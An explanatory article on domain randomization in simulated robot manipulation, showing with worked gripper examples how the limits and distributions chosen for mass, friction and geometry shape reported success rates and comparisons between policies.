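# Robustness of Simulated Robot Manipulation Policies over Ranges of Mass, Friction and Geometry

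## What does it mean to vary physics in a simulator?

A robot manipulation policy is the program that controls a robot while it handles objects. Many times a second, it reads the robot's observations, such as joint angles, camera images or touch readings, and outputs an action, often a small change in the target angle of each joint. Engineers can write policies by hand, but many recent ones are neural networks that learn by trial and error. This is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous on a real arm, so much of the learning happens in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and push on each other.

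Simulating a mug requires values for physical parameters such as its mass, friction coefficient, size and centre of mass. Researchers don't have exact values for every object a real robot will handle, so they sample them at random between two limits. Training a policy across many of these randomly generated worlds is called domain randomization. Researchers also test trained policies this way, so a 90% success rate means that the policy succeeded in 90% of the worlds sampled from the ranges they chose.

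### What the simulator computes at a contact

A simulator advances time in small steps. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2017) used steps of 0.002 seconds to simulate an arm pushing a puck across a table. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist et al., 2026) divides a simulator's work into three routines, and mass, geometry and friction each enter in a different routine.

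Rigid-body dynamics works out how everything would move if nothing touched. Mass matters here, because the same force accelerates a heavy object less. Collision detection then looks for surfaces that touch or nearly touch, and returns the distance between them and the direction in which they face each other. Those results depend on shape and size. Contact dynamics finally finds the forces. Two surfaces either separate and exert no force, or press on each other; they never pull. Friction acts sideways and obeys Coulomb's law,

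$$\lVert f_t\rVert \le \mu f_n,$$

where $f_n$ is the force pressing the surfaces together, $f_t$ the sideways friction force and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. While friction stays below the bound, the contact sticks. Sliding requires friction to reach the bound. The solver looks for forces that meet these conditions at all contacts together, so whether a grasp holds or slips comes out of the calculation.

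Mass and friction determine how hard a gripper must squeeze an object to hold it. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of an object, each with force $N$, can hold a mass $m$ against gravity $g$ only if $2\mu N \ge mg$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Doubling $m$ or halving $\mu$ doubles the force needed. A policy trained only on light, high-friction objects can therefore learn a squeeze too weak to hold a heavy, slippery one.

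Measuring the real object and entering the values in the simulator often works for mass. Friction is harder, because $\mu$ is not really a property of an object. Real friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick, deform and interlock. Beker and colleagues call practical contact models "phenomenological", meaning that they reproduce the effects of contact without simulating the mechanisms behind them. Friction can also vary a good deal across the surface of one object, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a single coefficient is at best a summary.

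The physics engine's conventions also affect what changing a parameter does. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, gives each surface a friction value and applies the larger of the two at a contact. In *FoLaSim* (2026), a simulator paper, the robot has friction 0.8 and a simulated apple 0.9, so the contact gets 0.9. Lowering the apple's friction to either 0.7 or 0.5 gives a contact friction of 0.8, so varying friction over part of a range can have no effect.

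Engines also simplify the contact laws to run fast. Some replace the smooth limit on friction with a flat-sided one, which, according to *CLASH* (2026), can misalign friction with the true direction of sliding. Others soften the contact and let surfaces overlap slightly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that in a tight insertion this softness can let a part slide into place where the real part would bind. Simulated parts can also jam where real ones would not. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to put pegs into holes. With tight clearances the simulated pegs jammed, probably because of approximate meshes and numerical error, so the team made the holes 10% larger.

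Measurements don't always determine a simulator's parameters. A grasp that never slips provides little information about sliding friction, and different combinations of motor strength, load and controller gain can produce nearly the same motion. Other errors come from what the model leaves out. If it treats a rubber gripper pad as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make the pad deform. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues conclude in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that a simulator remains an approximation even when its parameters have been identified very accurately. Randomizing the parameters is a way to make a policy tolerate the part of this error that different parameter values can represent.

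### One randomized episode

An episode is one attempt at the task. In the puck experiment it runs as follows.

1. The program draws a value for each of 95 randomized parameters. Puck mass falls between 0.1 and 0.4 kg, puck friction between 0.1 and 5, and the mass of each robot link between a quarter of its default and four times it. The probability distribution behind these draws is the sampling prior, and the lowest and highest values it can produce are its limits, or range. Peng and colleagues drew masses and frictions log-uniformly, which makes each doubling of the value equally likely.
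2. The simulator builds a world with those values and keeps them until the episode ends. Sensor noise and the delay between actions are exceptions and change at every step.
3. The policy runs for 100 decisions, about four seconds. It does not receive the drawn mass or friction, though a policy with memory can work something out from how the puck responds.
4. The program checks the result. The episode is a success if the puck ends within 7 cm of its target.

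Then the program draws a new world and starts again. The success rate is the share of successes, and Peng and colleagues computed it in simulation over 100 episodes. In symbols, if $s(\xi)$ is the probability that the policy completes the task in a world with parameters $\xi$, and $p(\xi)$ is the sampling prior, then

$$\text{success rate} = \int s(\xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

The policy determines $s$. The researcher chooses $p$.

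Holding the parameters constant within an episode is a convention. Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification, but there are practical reasons for it. In their example, resizing the cubes in a stack halfway through an episode without moving them makes the cubes either overlap or lose contact. Keeping mass constant is also realistic.

Training uses the same loop, with a running score in place of the yes-or-no check. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, lightly simplified, the learning algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

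$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\theta,\xi\right]\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, $\xi$ for the list of drawn physical parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. At step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the state of the robot and objects, $a_t$ is the action, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the return, the total score of one episode. The inner average runs over the episodes $\tau$ that can occur in one fixed world, which vary with starting positions and noise. The outer average runs over worlds, and it is the only thing domain randomization adds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

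In the puck task, the reward is 0 at each step where the puck is at the target and −1 otherwise. Without discounting, a policy that never gets the puck there scores −100 over 100 steps, and one that gets it there halfway through and keeps it there scores −50. Since the objective is an average over worlds, weighted by the sampling prior, a policy can fail completely in some worlds and make up for it with gains in others.

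### Where the idea came from

Randomized simulation is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method, which computes a result by repeated random sampling. Metropolis and Ulam described the method in 1949. In robotics, Muratore and colleagues point to 1995 work by Jakobi and others, who added random noise to sensors and motors during learning and achieved arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

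The modern version became prominent in 2017, and at first it concerned appearance. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images. They randomized textures, lights, camera position and the number of distracting objects, hoping that real images would amount to one more variation. The network located objects to within 1.5 cm on average in real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in the simulated images. The study did not vary physics, and the network produced object positions rather than robot movements.

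Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics in a paper that appeared online in October 2017 and is usually dated 2018. Among their predecessors, they name as the closest a study by Antonova and others that randomized friction and delay to teach a robot to pivot an object in its gripper. Peng and colleagues' comparison is still one of the clearest. The table gives success rates in randomized simulation and on the real arm. No policy was trained on the real arm.

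| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomized training, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real robot, shown here as the drop from the simulation column to the real one. For the policy with memory, the gap is two percentage points, well within the uncertainty of 28 trials (about six points either way). The success rate of the policy trained without randomization fell to zero. When Peng and colleagues retrained the policy with memory while keeping puck friction fixed, its real success rate fell to 0.48. So randomizing friction mattered on this task, though the evidence comes from one robot, one puck and a few dozen trials.

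Later researchers automated the choice of limits, some by widening them as the policy improves, others by fitting them to measurements from a real robot. Many researchers still set them by hand.

### Ranges in use in 2026

Three papers from 2026 use limits set by hand. *GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that closes a multi-fingered hand on an object and lifts it. *MANA* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot hand to pick up and use tongs, pliers, clothespins and syringes. Pan and colleagues had two tasks, the pegs and balancing a ball on a plate. "Nominal" means the object's default value.

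| Paper and task | Object mass | Object friction | Object size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, grasping | 0.5–3 × nominal | 0.5–1.5 | 0.96–1.04 × nominal | robustness, transfer to real robots |
| Yin and colleagues, hand tools | 0.8–1.2 × nominal | 0.5–1.5 × nominal | none listed | robustness, no over-fitting to one friction value |
| Pan and colleagues, peg | 0.03–0.04 kg | 0.2–0.4 (static) | none listed; six peg shapes | robustness to real-world variation |
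| Pan and colleagues, ball | 0.05–0.25 kg | 0.01–0.02 (static) | none listed | same |

All three papers state why they randomize, but none explains its choice of mass and friction limits, such as why a limit is three times nominal rather than two, or why a peg's mass stops at 40 grams. This omission is common: He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, remark that ranges "stay largely empirical", and Muratore and colleagues call the details of randomization crucial but rarely discussed. The papers do justify some related choices. Pan and colleagues say they made their holes 10% larger because of the jamming, and Yin and colleagues measured the stiffness of their tools with a force gauge before randomizing around the result.

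The entries are also harder to compare than they look. The numbers 0.5 and 1.5 appear twice in the friction column, once as coefficients and once as multipliers, and the two ranges match only if the nominal coefficient is 1. Mass ranges also depend on the nominal value. Liu and colleagues set the nominal density at 200 kg per cubic metre, so their range looks wide but covers only densities from 100 to 600. That excludes water, at 1,000, and the simulated apple in *FoLaSim*, at 850.

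The range of one parameter doesn't show how much the task varies, because the squeeze that two fingers need is proportional to $m/\mu$. If the object's own friction coefficient governs the contact, the largest required squeeze in Liu and colleagues' grasping task is 18 times the smallest. The ratio is 4.5 for Yin and colleagues' tools and about 2.7 for the peg. The phrase "we randomize mass and friction" describes how all of these policies were trained, although the ranges of squeeze they trained on differ widely.

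### Training ranges and test ranges

Every limit in that table is a training limit, which helps define the worlds in which the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Changing one would produce a different policy and require another training run, which took Liu and colleagues 24 hours on one graphics processor. A test range is used after training, when the program draws worlds from it and somebody counts the policy's successes, so changing a test limit affects only the score.

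The range of physics a policy is trained on can differ from the range it is tested on. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the policy without randomization was trained with a single fixed value for every parameter, then tested on randomized worlds. Its score of 0.51 therefore mostly measures out-of-distribution performance, meaning performance under conditions outside those in its training. The randomized policies were tested on the kind of worlds they had trained in, so their scores are in-distribution. The comparison is fair because all the policies faced the same kind of test. If each policy had been tested on its own training range, the one without randomization would have faced only the single world it was trained in. It might have scored well there, even though it failed all ten of its trials on the real arm.

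## How do the limits of a range change the success rate?

The success rate is the average of $s(\xi)$, the policy's chance of success in a world with parameters $\xi$, weighted by the tester's sampling prior $p(\xi)$. Most testers draw uniformly from a box $B$ of parameter values, so $p$ equals one over the box's volume $V$ inside the box and zero outside it:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B} s(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

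Moving a limit outward therefore adds new worlds and increases $V$, which gives each old world less weight.

Safety engineers use the same kind of average. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure probability of a car or an aircraft system as an expectation over a model of the disturbances it will meet. A tester who uses one fixed scene is still choosing a prior. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on the statistics of comparing robot policies, treats that case as a distribution with all its weight on one environment.

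### A gripper that squeezes with 20 newtons

A two-finger gripper shows the effect with nothing more than the area of a triangle. Suppose a policy always presses with 20 N per finger. The holding condition $2\mu N \ge mg$ then becomes

$$m \le \frac{2\mu \times 20}{9.81} = 4.08\,\mu ,$$

with the mass $m$ in kilograms. This assumes a grip in line with the centre of mass. Off-centre grips add a torque, and *Semi-Peaucellier Linkage and Differential Mechanism for Linear Pinching and Self-Adaptive Grasping* (2025), a gripper-design paper, shows that the force needed then also depends on the offset and on the object's tilt.

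On a chart with friction on the horizontal axis and mass on the vertical axis, each test range is a rectangle. The failure boundary is a straight line through the origin with a slope of 4.08, and the policy succeeds everywhere below it and fails everywhere above it. With uniform sampling, the success rate is the share of the rectangle's area that lies below the line.

In the narrow range, friction runs from 0.5 to 1.2 and mass from 0.1 to 2 kg. At the lowest friction, the gripper can hold 4.08 × 0.5 = 2.04 kg. The heaviest object is 2 kg, so the gripper can hold every object in the range and the success rate is 100%.

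**Slippery range: friction 0.1 to 1.2, mass 0.1 to 2 kg.** The rectangle is now 1.1 wide and 1.9 high, with an area of 2.09. The line crosses its left edge at 0.408 kg and its top edge at a friction of 0.4905. The failures fill the triangle above the line in the upper left corner, which is 0.3905 wide and 1.592 high:

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.3905 \times 1.592 = 0.311, \qquad 1-\frac{0.311}{2.09} = 85.1\%.$$

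**Heavy range: friction 0.1 to 1.2, mass 0.1 to 4 kg.** The rectangle's area is 1.1 × 3.9 = 4.29. The line reaches the top edge at a friction of 0.981, and the triangle grows to 0.881 by 3.592:

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.881 \times 3.592 = 1.582, \qquad 1-\frac{1.582}{4.29} = 63.1\%.$$

The policy and gripper are the same in all three cases, so the score fell from 100% to 63% because the rectangle moved.

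Widening a range can also raise the success rate. If the tester keeps the slippery range but raises the upper friction limit from 1.2 to 2, the rectangle's area grows to 3.61 while the failure triangle's stays at 0.311, so the success rate goes from 85.1% to 91.4%. The rate rises only because the added worlds are all easy for the same policy.

Geometry works in the same way. Say the gripper opens to 8 cm, and the tester adds object widths drawn uniformly from 2 to 10 cm to the slippery range. A quarter of the objects no longer fit between the fingers, so the success rate drops from 85.1% to 63.8%. That is within a point of the score on the heavy range, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the failures differ. On the heavy range, the failures are objects that slip out of the fingers, whereas here they also include many objects that the gripper never picks up.

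### Ranges that cannot rank policies

A second policy presses with 30 N per finger and can hold 6.12 kg per unit of friction, so it can lift heavier objects than the first at the same friction. The table repeats the calculation for both policies and adds an extreme range with masses up to 40 kg.

| Range | Friction | Mass (kg) | 20 N policy | 30 N policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5–1.2 | 0.1–2 | 100% | 100% |
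| Slippery | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–2 | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| Heavy | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–4 | 63.1% | 78.1% |
| Extreme | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–40 | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The narrow range doesn't separate the policies because it stops short of the failure boundary, so any policy that squeezes with at least 20 N gets 100%. On the extreme range, both policies rarely succeed, and their success rates differ by only about 3 percentage points. With 100 trials per policy, the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points, so the test could easily rank them in the wrong order. On the heavy range, the difference is 15 points, with a standard error of about 6.

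Low scores on a very wide range are also mostly due to physical limits. If the gripper's motor can't deliver more than 30 N, no policy for that gripper can score above 78.1% on the heavy range or 9.7% on the extreme range by pinching alone. A reader who doesn't know these limits could mistake a score of 9.7% on the extreme range for a poor result, when it is the best possible.

Simulated grasps also show differences at low friction that a test at higher friction can miss. *FIRMGrasp* (2026) lifted seven objects and then pulled on them sideways at several friction values. At a friction of 0.7, all 51 lifted grasps survived the pull. At 0.2, about half did, ranging from 4 out of 4 for a cube to 0 out of 5 for a mustard bottle. These samples are small and compare objects rather than policies. *GraspADMM* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two methods of generating grasps for robot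 hands. The standard test uses a friction of 0.6. *GraspADMM* removed the friction that resists twisting and lowered ordinary friction in steps from 0.5 to 0.1, and its method's lead over the other was most pronounced at 0.1.

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows that whole benchmarks can also be too easy or too hard to separate policies well. The best policies score close to 100% on older benchmarks, while most policies start out in single digits on newer ones. This difficulty comes from the tasks rather than from ranges of mass or friction, but the paper's statistical model also applies to ranges. It sets a policy's odds of success equal to its capability divided by the difficulty of the task. If one policy is 1.5 times as capable as another, it scores 60% where the weaker policy scores 50%, but only 98.7% where the weaker scores 98%, and 3% where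 the weaker scores 2%. So a range is most useful for ranking policies when the failure boundary runs through the middle of it.

### Scores from different ranges

Success rates measured over different ranges aren't directly comparable. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a Franka robot arm succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials at a friction of 0.05 and in more than 70% at frictions above 0.8, so its overall success rate depends heavily on where the friction range begins and ends.

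*PiHand* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because it changes one physical parameter at a time and tests three methods under identical conditions. A pair of simulated hands had to pick up an object from a table and move it along a given path. One baseline explored joint commands directly, and the other explored combinations of hand motions it had already learned without objects. All three policies trained at a friction of 0.7 and normal mass, so the other rows are out-of-distribution tests.

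| Test condition | Direct exploration | Hand-motion baseline | *PiHand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.35 | 53.8% | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| Friction 0.7, normal mass | 58.5% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Friction 2.1 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 78.2% |
| Mass × 2 | 48.2% | 40.3% | 71.4% |
| Mass × 4 | 27.6% | 20.6% | 64.0% |

Changing friction raises or lowers the success rates of all three methods together without changing their order. But if one research group had tested the hand-motion baseline at a friction of 2.1 and another had tested *PiHand* at 0.35, the baseline would have come out ahead, 69.0% to 68.5%. At equal friction it trails by 9 or 10 points. Such a mismatch is plausible, since two earlier systems that the paper discusses used friction values of 1.0 and 1.5, while *PiHand* used 0.7. *PiHand* rebuilt the baselines in its own simulator because such differences in physics "fundamentally alter the difficulty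 of the task".

The range of masses tested can change the order of the two baselines. The hand-motion baseline beats direct exploration by about 4 points at normal mass but loses by 8 at double mass. Averaged over half and normal mass, the hand-motion baseline ranks higher, 63.4% to 59.1%. Averaged over all four masses, from half to four times normal, it ranks lower, 46.9% to 48.5%. These results come from a single training run of each method. Over three runs, the two baselines were practically tied at normal mass, so their order there is uncertain. However, the hand-motion baseline's drop under heavier objects is much larger than the variation between runs, and *PiHand* stays first in every row of the results. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test platform for humanoid robots, reports similar reversals for changes in lighting, camera and scene appearance, where the best policy under mild changes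 may not stay best under strong ones.

The choice of starting positions has a similar effect on real robots. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting conditions, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall. Both always succeeded from three of the starts, so without those starts their success rates would have been 30% and 50%, from 10 trials each. The team warns that giving each policy a different mix of starts could make one look much better than the other by chance.

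If the log keeps the drawn parameters and outcome of every trial, a tester can sometimes repair a comparison afterwards by reweighting the trials to a different prior. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) does this during training by drawing worlds uniformly and multiplying each result by the ratio of the new density to the uniform one. For uniform ranges, this means discarding the trials that fall outside the new range. Out of 1,000 gripper trials on the heavy range, about 487 have a mass of 2 kg or less, and about 85% of those succeed, which recovers the score on the slippery range. Reweighting can't extend a range to values that were never drawn. The narrow range contains no trials with a friction below 0.5, so its results can't be reweighted to estimate how the policy does at 0.2.

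Without the log, readers cannot tell from an average where in the range a policy fails. *DexRepNet++* (2026) reports 90.8% success for a grasping policy with friction drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A fifth of those simulated worlds have a friction below 0.2. If all the failures occurred there, the policy would succeed in only 54% of those worlds, and the average would still be 90.8%. The paper also reports success at fixed friction values, including 82.9% at 0.2, which help readers interpret the average.

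### The friction test in *SIMPACT*

In *SIMPACT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) had to decide what to conclude when a planner, rather than a trained policy, fails only outside the chosen range. Their system gives one image of a scene to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, and asks it to estimate the objects' mass and friction. The system then builds a simulation from those estimates, uses it to test and improve candidate movements, and sends the best plan to a real arm.

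One of the tasks is to push a carton forward until it lines up with others, without knocking it over. Friction decides how high the robot can safely push. Sliding the carton takes a force of $\mu m g$. Applied at height $h$, that force tips a carton of depth $w$ over its front edge when $\mu m g h > m g w/2$, or

$$h > \frac{w}{2\mu}.$$

At a friction coefficient of 0.5, pushing a carton at a height greater than its depth tips it over. At 0.01, the height limit is 50 times the depth, so in practice the carton never tips.

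To see how much a bad friction estimate would hurt, Liu, Yao and colleagues varied the coefficient and recorded the success rate:

| Friction coefficient | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

They explain that at very high friction the carton won't move, and at very low friction it doesn't topple at any pushing height, so the simulation presumably gives the planner no reason to push low. They also note that these extreme values lie outside the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that the vision-language model predicted, and conclude that the method is robust to estimation errors within a valid range.

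The data partly support the prediction. Only one of the five tested values, 0.5, lies in the predicted range, at its upper limit. But the planner also did well at 0.2 and 1.0, on either side of the range, so a sudden failure at 0.4 would be surprising. All five success rates are multiples of 20%, which is consistent with five trials per value, so the difference between 80% and 100% may be a single failed push. The test narrows the failure boundaries only to somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2 and somewhere between 1 and 10.

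The planner's average success rate depends on the friction limits chosen. It is 60% over all five tested values, 87% over the middle three, and 80% at the only value inside the predicted range. Sampling friction uniformly from 0.01 to 10 would put nine tenths of the simulated worlds above 1, where the success rate falls from 80% to 0%, and log-uniform sampling would give a different average.

It is reasonable to ignore the failures at 0.01 and 10, because a cardboard carton on a table will almost never have a friction coefficient like that. Any sensible prior for this task gives those worlds almost no weight in the integral. This reasoning relies on what people know about cardboard and tables, and the model's predicted range adds little to it. That range is the spread of ten answers from the model, and similar answers show that the model is consistent but not that it is right. If the success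 rate had collapsed at 0.6, the predicted range would have been a poor reason to ignore the failures there, even though 0.6 is outside it.

Vision-language models can consistently underestimate friction. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest force with which a soft-fingered gripper could lift each of 129 objects. For most objects, the effective friction coefficient was well above 1. When prompted for a grip force without any examples, the three models tested typically used lower friction values and so overestimated the force. For an opened box of crackers, one model used a coefficient of about 0.6, and its estimate was 2.75 times the force needed, enough to crush the box. Part of the error comes from the soft fingers, which bend around an object in a way that a single friction coefficient doesn't capture, and contact between a carton and a table is simpler.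 Still, a test range with limits set by the models' guesses would have missed most of the real objects.

A sound range is based on evidence about the conditions where the robot will work. LibreTexts' *Calculating a Failure Probability*, a textbook chapter, makes the general point that the probability density has to be meaningful and suggests estimating it from data, for instance by sampling a population. The result is then the chance of failure under the next random set of conditions, or how often failures occur across the population. Neither interpretation holds if someone picked the range because the policy does well inside it. For the carton, the evidence could be a few dozen measurements of friction between real cartons and real tables. If they all fell between 0.3 and 0.5, a failure at 10 would be irrelevant, and so would one at 0.6, provided the measured cartons were like the ones the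 robot will meet.

An easier option is to look values up. *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) draws object friction uniformly from 0.4 to 1.0, using coefficients from a manufacturer's reference chart for dry contact. Readers can check the values against the chart and see that they are no reason to ignore a failure on a wet glass. The simulator combines the object's friction with a separate value for the fingertips, so the effective coefficient runs only from 0.37 to 0.59. A gripper test over "friction 0.4 to 1.0" can therefore be much narrower than it sounds, and it may unintentionally stop short of the failure boundary.

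## Is uniform sampling a neutral choice?

Two testers can agree on the limits of a range and still measure different success rates for the same policy, because the limits don't determine how often each value between them is sampled. Testers usually sample uniformly, which makes intervals of equal length equally likely, but the result depends on which parameter they sample. Engineers can describe the same object by its side length, volume or mass, and sampling side length uniformly gives a non-uniform distribution of volume and mass.

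Take wooden cubes with a density of 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre and sides drawn uniformly from 4 to 8 cm. Their masses run from 32 to 256 grams, and the middle of that range is 144 grams. A cube weighs 144 grams when its side is $\sqrt[3]{288} = 6.60$ cm, so the share of cubes in the lighter half of the mass range is

$$\frac{6.60-4}{8-4} = 65\%.$$

Suppose a tester samples cubes of equal density with sides of 4 to 8 cm. If the tester draws the side length uniformly, half the cubes have sides shorter than 6 cm. If the tester draws the mass uniformly, only 34% do. A gripper that drops heavy cubes therefore scores better when the tester draws the side length, although both tests could truthfully be reported as "uniform sampling, sides of 4 to 8 cm".

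### Bertrand's paradox

Philosophers of probability discuss this problem under the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named. The principle assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nobody knows a reason to favour one. It works well for the six faces of a die but gives contradictory answers for a continuous quantity. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if side length is uniformly distributed, 1/4 if face area is, and 1/8 if volume is.

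Joseph Bertrand had made the same point in the late 1880s with a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one samples the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint uniformly. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* explains that indifference over a continuum requires a measure, a rule for how much of the space each set of possibilities takes up, before the probability of a set can be its share of the whole. A tester who writes "uniform from 4 to 8 cm" has chosen length as the measure, although ignorance about the cubes gave no reason to prefer length to mass.

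The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that some of these problems do have a unique answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that the answer to Bertrand's problem must not depend on the circle's size or position, because Bertrand specified neither. Only 1/2 meets that requirement. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 tosses fitted the prediction.

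For a positive quantity of unknown scale, similar reasoning leads to the log-uniform distribution, whose density is proportional to $1/x$. It is attractive for physical parameters because a log-uniform quantity stays log-uniform when multiplied by a constant or raised to a power. If the cubes' sides are log-uniform from 4 to 8 cm, their masses are log-uniform from 32 to 256 grams, so the tester gets the same distribution of cubes by drawing either side or mass.

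Symmetry arguments do not make log-uniform sampling neutral either. Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. A simulator's range also has a definite scale, since someone has set its smallest and largest values. Jaynes conceded that having no reason to prefer one event to another doesn't make the two occur equally often. Symmetry arguments cannot show that the sampled values resemble those of the objects a robot will meet.

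### The gripper with log-uniform friction

The gripper that squeezes with 20 N can hold $4.08\mu$ kilograms, and it succeeded in 85.1% of worlds with friction uniform from 0.1 to 1.2 and mass uniform from 0.1 to 2 kg. Suppose the tester keeps those limits and the uniform masses but draws friction log-uniformly. The density of friction is then $1/(\mu \ln 12)$, where 12 is the ratio of the limits. Below a friction of 0.4905 the gripper holds only the lighter objects, and above it holds them all:

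$$\int_{0.1}^{0.4905}\frac{4.08\mu-0.1}{1.9}\cdot\frac{d\mu}{\mu\ln 12}\;+\;\int_{0.4905}^{1.2}\frac{d\mu}{\mu\ln 12}\;=\;0.304+0.360\;=\;66.4\%.$$

The success rate falls by almost 19 points because the share of worlds with friction below 0.4905 rises from 36% to 64%. Drawing the mass log-uniformly has the opposite effect, since it produces more light objects:

| | Mass uniform | Mass log-uniform |
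|---|---|---|
| Friction uniform | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Friction log-uniform | 66.4% | 83.0% |

Engineers also express friction as an angle, the steepest slope on which an object stays put, and there is no physical reason to prefer the coefficient to the angle. If the tester samples both mass and this angle uniformly, keeping the same two friction extremes, the success rate is 80%.

The sampling distribution also affects comparisons between policies. The 30 N policy's lead over the 20 N policy grows from about 7 points with uniform friction to about 13 with log-uniform friction (79.2% versus 66.4%), because log-uniform sampling draws more test cases from the friction values where the extra force matters.

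Log-uniform sampling makes the most difference when the upper limit is many times the lower one. RoboVerse's *Domain Randomization*, a simulator tutorial, recommends it for friction that spans several orders of magnitude. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* drew puck friction log-uniformly from 0.1 to 5, which put 59% of the pucks below 1. Uniform sampling would have put only 18% there and given the rest unusually high friction.

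Log-uniform sampling also suits parameters that researchers write as multiples of a nominal value. A uniform multiplier from 0.5 to 2 increases the value two thirds of the time, even though the range runs from halving to doubling. *ViLoMan* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that move and handle objects, draws its joint stiffness multiplier log-uniformly from this range, which makes increases and decreases equally common, but it draws foot friction uniformly from 0.3 to 1.2. Liu and colleagues draw their mass multiplier uniformly from 0.5 to 3, so 80% of their training objects are heavier than nominal.

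Readers can't always tell which distribution a test used. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, varies object mass from 0.125 to 4 times nominal without stating the distribution. Uniform sampling would make 77% of the objects heavier than nominal, while log-uniform sampling would make only 40% heavier. *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data* (2024) lists several joint settings as log-uniform from 0 to 0.01, which is impossible as written because the density $1/x$ has infinite area near zero.

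For the same reason, a result from log-uniform sampling depends heavily on the lower limit. If the tester lowers the gripper's minimum friction from 0.1 to 0.01, log-uniform sampling puts 48% of all worlds in the added range, compared with 8% under uniform sampling.

### Edges and corners

With many parameters, almost every sampled world is extreme in some respect. Call a parameter "at an edge" if its value falls in the outer 5% at either end of its range, which happens in 10% of uniform draws. With 13 independent parameters, the number of attributes in *RoboTwin-Phys*, the chance that at least one is at an edge is

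$$1-0.9^{13} = 75\%.$$

In 38% of episodes, two or more parameters are at an edge of their ranges. All 13 parameters fall in the middle half of their ranges in only one of every 8,192 episodes, on average. Most sampled worlds are therefore unusual in at least one parameter.

Uniform sampling rarely tests any particular combination of extremes. For example, only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of episodes have friction in the lowest tenth of its range and mass in the highest tenth. Zhang and colleagues use 100 episodes per task, and a run of that size has a $0.99^{100} = 37\%$ chance of including no such episode. It has another 37% chance of including exactly one, which is too few to estimate a success rate. Adding a third condition, such as a width in the top tenth, reduces the share to 0.1% of episodes. A run of 100 then has a 90% chance of including none, and the tester needs about 3,000 episodes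 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

In the gripper test, this corner contains objects of 1.81 to 2 kg with a friction of at most 0.21. The 20 N policy can hold at most 0.86 kg at that friction, so it fails in every such world, but the corner accounts for only one of the 15 percentage points the policy loses over the whole range. A policy that failed only in a corner like this could score 99%.

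A corner's share of episodes also depends on the sampling distribution. Log-uniform sampling puts 30% of the friction values between 0.1 and 0.21, which triples the corner's share to 3%. A run of 100 episodes then has only a 5% chance of missing the corner.

### Parameters drawn separately

The corner arithmetic multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the parameters are independent, meaning that the value of one does not help predict the value of another. Simulated parameters usually are independent because the program draws each one separately. But the properties of real objects are often correlated. A larger cup usually weighs more, and a wet bottle is usually slippery.

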